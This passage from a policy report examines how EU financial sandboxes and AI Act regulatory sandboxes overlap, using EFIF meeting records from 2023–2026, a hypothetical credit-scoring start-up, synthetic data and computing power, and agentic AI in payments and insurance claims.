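EU legislators can also write an experiment into law, as they did with the DLT Pilot Regime for trading and settlement systems. The pilot makes the same exemptions available in every member state, which cooperation between national sandboxes cannot do. The law firm Arendt describes it as a flexible EU-wide regime, which the Commission has proposed to expand. But every such experiment needs its own legislation, and the pilot covers only one technology. The Commission's market integration package of December 2025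 would also add support for innovation in the financial sector to ESMA's mandate, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. That wording alone would not allow ESMA to admit firms to tests or waive rules for them.

The Commission has since turned to sandboxes in general. In November 2025, Science|Business reported that the Commission was considering an EU-wide definition and basic rules for sandboxes, which would allow more cross-border cooperation. On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation, which would not bind member states. Its press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), describes a common framework for sandboxes "in areas not yet covered by EU legislation".

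It is unclear whether this includes finance. EU law covers most financial services in detail but has no general rules for financial sandboxes, so the answer depends on which kind of legislation the Commission meant. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 4 December 2026) reports that member states have since agreed on the common principles. Sandboxes under these principles may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, but a recommendation cannot give a national supervisor the power to suspend binding EU financial law.

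In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) is more hopeful about the Commission's proposal. He argues that it is a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and could help build a shared European culture of innovation. Over time, the Austrian and Spanish sandboxes might come to work similarly, which would make parallel tests easier to arrange without requiring either supervisor to accept the other's results.

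## Work on artificial intelligence, 2023–2026

Artificial intelligence was one of the themes participants chose for EFIF at its launch in 2019, but four years later it was still one technology among several. In their 2023 review, the ESAs grouped questions about the regulatory treatment of AI with those about cloud computing, blockchain and APIs. Together, these questions ranked just behind those about licences and firms' specific obligations. In sandboxes, AI was among the technologies firms tested most often, along with distributed ledgers, APIs and big data.

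The EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, included a new type of scheme, the AI regulatory sandbox, which the ESAs said member states would be encouraged to set up. Most financial supervisors had not yet formed a view on how to coordinate their own sandboxes with this and other new EU schemes, but they expected to work closely with whichever authorities would oversee the Act. This left open whether a company with an AI product for banks would apply to one sandbox or two.

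AI has ranked high in EFIF's quarterly survey of hubs and sandboxes since then, but without a clear lead over other technologies. In February 2025 it led the enabling technologies, narrowly ahead of APIs. In the second quarter of 2025 it came behind distributed ledgers and a group of other technologies, according to EFIF's September summary. By February 2026, members reported "continued" interest in AI but "increased" interest in distributed ledgers. The published results include no percentages for AI.

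The survey probably understates how much AI matters in finance, since it may miss questions that firms take straight to supervisors. It also covers little of the insurance sector, and EIOPA told members in September 2025 that innovation in that sector mostly concerned AI.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. Many of the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company can use an AI regulatory sandbox to develop and test an AI system under supervision before putting it on the market. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, although countries can share one or join an existing one (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*).

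The company and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan. The authority then explains how to meet the Act's requirements, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and can suspend the test if nothing effectively reduces them. Afterwards it writes an exit report on the activities and results. The bodies that later check the system must take the report "positively into account", which should speed up their work, but they do not have to approve the system.

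A company in the sandbox remains liable for any damage it causes to others, but authorities may not fine it for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws only where the authorities responsible for those laws actively supervised the system and gave guidance. A lender would therefore need its financial supervisor to take part to be protected from fines under financial law. Article 57 requires the authority in charge of the sandbox to involve other authorities when a system falls within their remit.

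Article 58 requires the Commission to write common rules for these sandboxes. According to *Article 58* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rules must give small companies free access, apart from exceptional costs, and require authorities to decide on applications within three months. Participation in one country's sandbox must also have the same legal effects across the EU. EFIF's procedure for cross-border testing has no comparable provision.

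Under Article 59, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, sandbox participants may reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in certain fields. These fields include health, the environment, transport and public administration, but not ordinary consumer lending.

The two types of sandbox differ in several ways:

| | Financial sandbox | AI regulatory sandbox |
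| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Test a financial product, service or business model | Develop, train, test and validate an AI system before it goes on the market |
| Legal basis | National law and the supervisor's own powers | Articles 57–59 of the AI Act |
| Availability | Each country decides whether to have one | Every member state must provide access to one |
| Authority in charge | Financial supervisor | Authority competent under the AI Act, which may be a financial supervisor |
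| Fines | No general EU protection | No AI Act fines for a company that follows the plan and guidance in good faith |

Article 57 leaves existing financial sandboxes in place. Member states must make sure that the authorities running the two types cooperate.

### One credit score under two sets of rules

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The start-up whose model turns a year of bank transactions into a credit score will therefore have to check the quality of its training data, document the model, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Financial law raises separate questions, such as whether the start-up needs authorisation to read customers' bank accounts and whether the lender using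 the score is properly assessing borrowers' ability to repay.

In a financial sandbox, the supervisor might let a lender use the score for 300 applicants and check whether the applicants understand what data they are sharing. In an AI sandbox, the authority might concentrate on the model and find that it underrates freelancers because their income is irregular. The start-up could use some of the same evidence in both, since a score that is often wrong is a problem for both the lender and the applicant. But an exit report from the AI sandbox would not give the start-up a financial licence, and a successful financial test would not show that the model complied with the AI Act.

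The two authorities could also give conflicting advice. The financial supervisor might want the model to stay the same throughout the test so it can compare results, while the AI authority might want the start-up to retrain the model as soon as the problem with freelancers appears. A joint plan could set out when the start-up may change the model.

The financial supervisor may have a role under both laws. When a financial institution supplies or uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, Article 74 of the AI Act makes its supervisor the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. A country may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. Even where the financial supervisor enforces the Act, another body may run the AI sandbox.

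### The February 2025 meeting

EFIF members discussed these overlaps in detail on 21 February 2025. ESMA began with a simple survey of how ready countries were to open AI sandboxes. According to EFIF's summary, many were unsure what to do next, about a year and a half before the original deadline. Spain, among the countries further ahead, was already running a pilot. Iceland's central bank was considering both an AI sandbox and a general innovation sandbox. The ACPR, France's banking and insurance supervisor, had set up an internal task force on the Act and invited other authorities to exchange views.

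Alex Moltzau then spoke for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps implement the Act. The AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, had recently formed a subgroup on sandboxes. Pilots were due to start by October 2025, and the EUSAiR consortium was helping authorities prepare their IT and operations.

The AI Office had sent member states an unpublished discussion paper as a basis for the Commission's common rules. Member states commented on which features should be mandatory, how far countries could adapt a sandbox to local conditions, whether companies should enter in groups or at any time, and how to share experts. Financial supervisors had already faced some of these choices in their own sandboxes.

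ESMA proposed that EFIF pass on "generalised" lessons from that experience. Members saw limited value in operational details such as staff numbers. They recommended mapping the duties in the AI Act onto the rules for each financial sector, and some also called for shared technical tools and networks of experts.

The map members proposed could show a credit-scoring start-up which of a lender's existing checks on its models also help meet the AI Act, and where it needs new ones. Any company selling AI to financial institutions could use the map without entering a sandbox. Keeping it accurate would take legal work because financial rules differ between sectors and partly between countries.

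The Swedish financial supervisor asked whether Articles 58 and 59 required authorities or participants to provide IT infrastructure. A firm usually brings a working product to a financial sandbox, but a company that is still training a model may need powerful computers and secure storage. ESMA replied that an AI Office support programme would help authorities meet the infrastructure requirements, and that start-ups and other small entrants should not bear an undue burden.

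This reply did not settle how much an authority would have to provide. Article 58 requires the Commission's rules to ensure that sandboxes "facilitate the development of tools and infrastructure" for testing. An authority could reasonably take that to mean helping companies find computing power rather than paying for it.

Members also asked whether EFIF could coordinate financial and AI sandboxes. EFIF was suited to the role in one respect, because several of its members expected to become market surveillance authorities. But AI authorities from outside finance do not normally belong to EFIF, and the Act already assigns their coordination to the AI Board. The AI Office said that countries were working on coordination at national level and that sandboxes should be linked to the EU's testing and experimentation facilities to avoid duplication. The published summary records no decision to give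 EFIF the role.

### What became of the plan

By May 2025, a small group of EFIF volunteers had answered questions from the AI Office's discussion paper. According to EFIF's summary of that month's meeting, they advised on what information to collect before a company applies, how to select participants, how mature a project should be and what terms to set. ESMA was due to present the final recommendations to the AI Board's subgroup in June.

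The volunteers therefore worked on how to run a sandbox. The published account of their work does not mention the map of AI Act duties and financial rules that members had preferred. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the subgroup helps the Commission draft the common rules, which then go to a committee before adoption. EFIF's later summaries include neither the final recommendations nor the subgroup's response, so it is hard to judge whether the advice changed anything.

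Individual authorities continued their own preparations, and some proposed aligning their fintech sandboxes with the AI Act. In November 2025, members asked the Bank of Greece about the possible role of an AI-focused sandbox. The 2026 plan they supported at the same meeting included no separate initiative on AI sandboxes, according to EFIF, although work on AI could continue under the general heading of new technologies.

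### The law in December 2026

National AI sandboxes must be operational by 2 August 2027. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed it by a year. The regulation also delayed the main duties for credit scoring and other high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act until 2 December 2027.

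These dates leave little time for a company that waits for a sandbox to open at the deadline. If the credit-scoring start-up applied on 2 August 2027 and the authority took the full three months to decide, the start-up would have about a month left before the duties applied.

The start-up could also avoid many of the duties for a while by launching early. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Launching early is therefore less useful for a company that expects to redesign its model often. The exemption weakens the incentive to enter a sandbox first, although a lender might still want evidence that the system would comply.

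The European Commission invited comments on its draft common rules until 13 January 2026 (*Regulatory Sandboxes*), and the European Data Protection Supervisor commented on the draft on 6 March (EDPS, 2026). The Commission had not adopted the rules by 1 April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), and does not appear to have done so by December.

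The Research Service warned that some authorities might have more resources than others and that companies might choose the least strict sandbox. EU-wide recognition of sandbox results could make this more tempting. Common rules on entry conditions and exit reports could limit the problem if authorities applied them in similar ways.

The 2026 regulation also allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox, which could admit only systems that the Office supervises. These are systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

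A start-up that builds its credit score on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox. So would a bank that used its own general-purpose model, because the law leaves such systems with financial supervisors. This exception does not cover systems built into very large online platforms, so a loan-assessment tool in one of these would seem to fall under the AI Office, even if a financial supervisor oversaw the lending. That could add another authority to the supervision of BigTechs.

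In September 2025, EFIF members reported that they were preparing for designation as market surveillance authorities under the AI Act. The forum's published summaries do not list the national financial supervisors that took on this role. The default in Article 74 does not identify them either, because countries may designate other authorities.

### Synthetic data and computing power

A credit-scoring start-up needs data on many borrowers to train a useful model, but real loan records are confidential. The Commission's Synthetic Data Hub, part of its Digital Finance Platform, partly solves this problem by offering synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate patterns in real data. In principle, a company can use them to train a model or find faults in its software without seeing any real person's file.

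The hub was already part of the platform in 2023, when the ESAs described it as a source of synthetic supervisory data for testing products and training models. By February 2025 it had received 80 access requests from the market and approved 57 (71%). These figures measure interest in the data, but not how many companies trained a model or whether the models worked on real customers.

In September 2025, the Commission said the data came mainly from credit agencies and that it would soon add more datasets. It is unclear whether these were credit bureaus, which hold records on borrowers, or rating agencies, which assess companies and governments. Data from credit bureaus would be much more useful to the credit-scoring start-up. EFIF members asked which countries were taking part and what types of data were available, and wanted a demonstration, if possible, before committing. The Commission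 offered a technical session in October and help from its own data specialists.

If lenders rejected freelancers too often in the past, synthetic data that reproduces those decisions could teach a new model to do the same. Synthetic data may also leave out rare cases, because the software that generates it imitates the general pattern. A company would therefore still need to test its model on real data. Under the AI Act, a company may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to correct bias in a high-risk system only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work effectively.

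In May 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority showed EFIF members its Supercharged Sandbox, which gives companies both synthetic data and computing power. It is one possible approach to the infrastructure problem that Sweden had raised, which data alone does not solve. Members asked whether the purpose of such digital sandboxes was innovation or regulation, and stressed the need for clear measures of results. The purpose affects which results an authority should measure, since a company can build a better product in a sandbox without resolving any legal questions.

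In September 2025, the chip company NVIDIA presented a "sandbox-as-a-service" in which its software would support secure testing. Financial institutions could run AI on their own processors, in a public cloud or on rented capacity in what NVIDIA called sovereign AI factories, including one for banking in Frankfurt. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in such arrangements, and an authority that adopted one would have to decide who would pay and how easily it could change supplier.

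### Agentic AI

Members asked NVIDIA about agentic AI, software that can take a series of actions for a user, and returned to the subject on 12 February 2026. The consultancy Oliver Wyman described how customers might complete purchases inside a conversation with an AI system. According to EFIF's summary, the payments company Stripe and the insurer NN Group then presented in a session on AI agents.

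Stripe explained how an AI agent might help a customer choose a product or buy it for them. It mentioned strong customer authentication, fraud and liability as policy questions. EU payment rules often require strong customer authentication, which means that the customer confirms an online payment with two separate forms of proof, such as a password and a phone. The confirmation is normally tied to a particular amount and recipient.

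An agent makes this harder. Suppose a customer tells it to buy running shoes for less than €120, and it finds a pair at €95 the next morning. The customer did not know the shop or the final price when giving the instruction. The agent could ask for confirmation before paying, but this would be less convenient. If the customer gave broader permission in advance, they would not need to be present, but the payment company would need a reliable way to check the limits of that permission.

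It may also be unclear who should pay when something goes wrong. If the agent buys the wrong shoes, the mistake might lie in the customer's instruction, the agent's software or the shop's description. If a criminal takes control of the agent, the customer may never have agreed to the purchase. Members asked how agents would interact with payment systems and how to allocate responsibility when agents act for users, but the summary records no agreed answer.

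NN Group described AI agents that process insurance claims. They analyse large amounts of complex information and send a claim to a person when documents are missing or inconsistent. NN Group reported very good accuracy but said human oversight remained important. The summary gives no error rate or number of claims.

Members agreed that agents were fallible and needed appropriate human checks. The checks that NN Group described would catch a missing repair bill more easily than a convincing forgery. They might also miss a valid claim that the system rejected even though all the documents were in order. An insurer could look for such errors by having staff review a random sample of completed claims, including some that raised no warning.

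The AI Act would not automatically require such a review. Its high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but does not mention claims handling. Other rules on insurance and data protection still apply, so the insurer would have to work out what they require.

Stripe and NN Group could describe how the technology works in practice, but both had an interest in its wider acceptance. The agenda included no presentation from a consumer organisation. EFIF's next meeting was scheduled for 19 May 2026, but no summary of that or any later meeting appears to have been published by early December.
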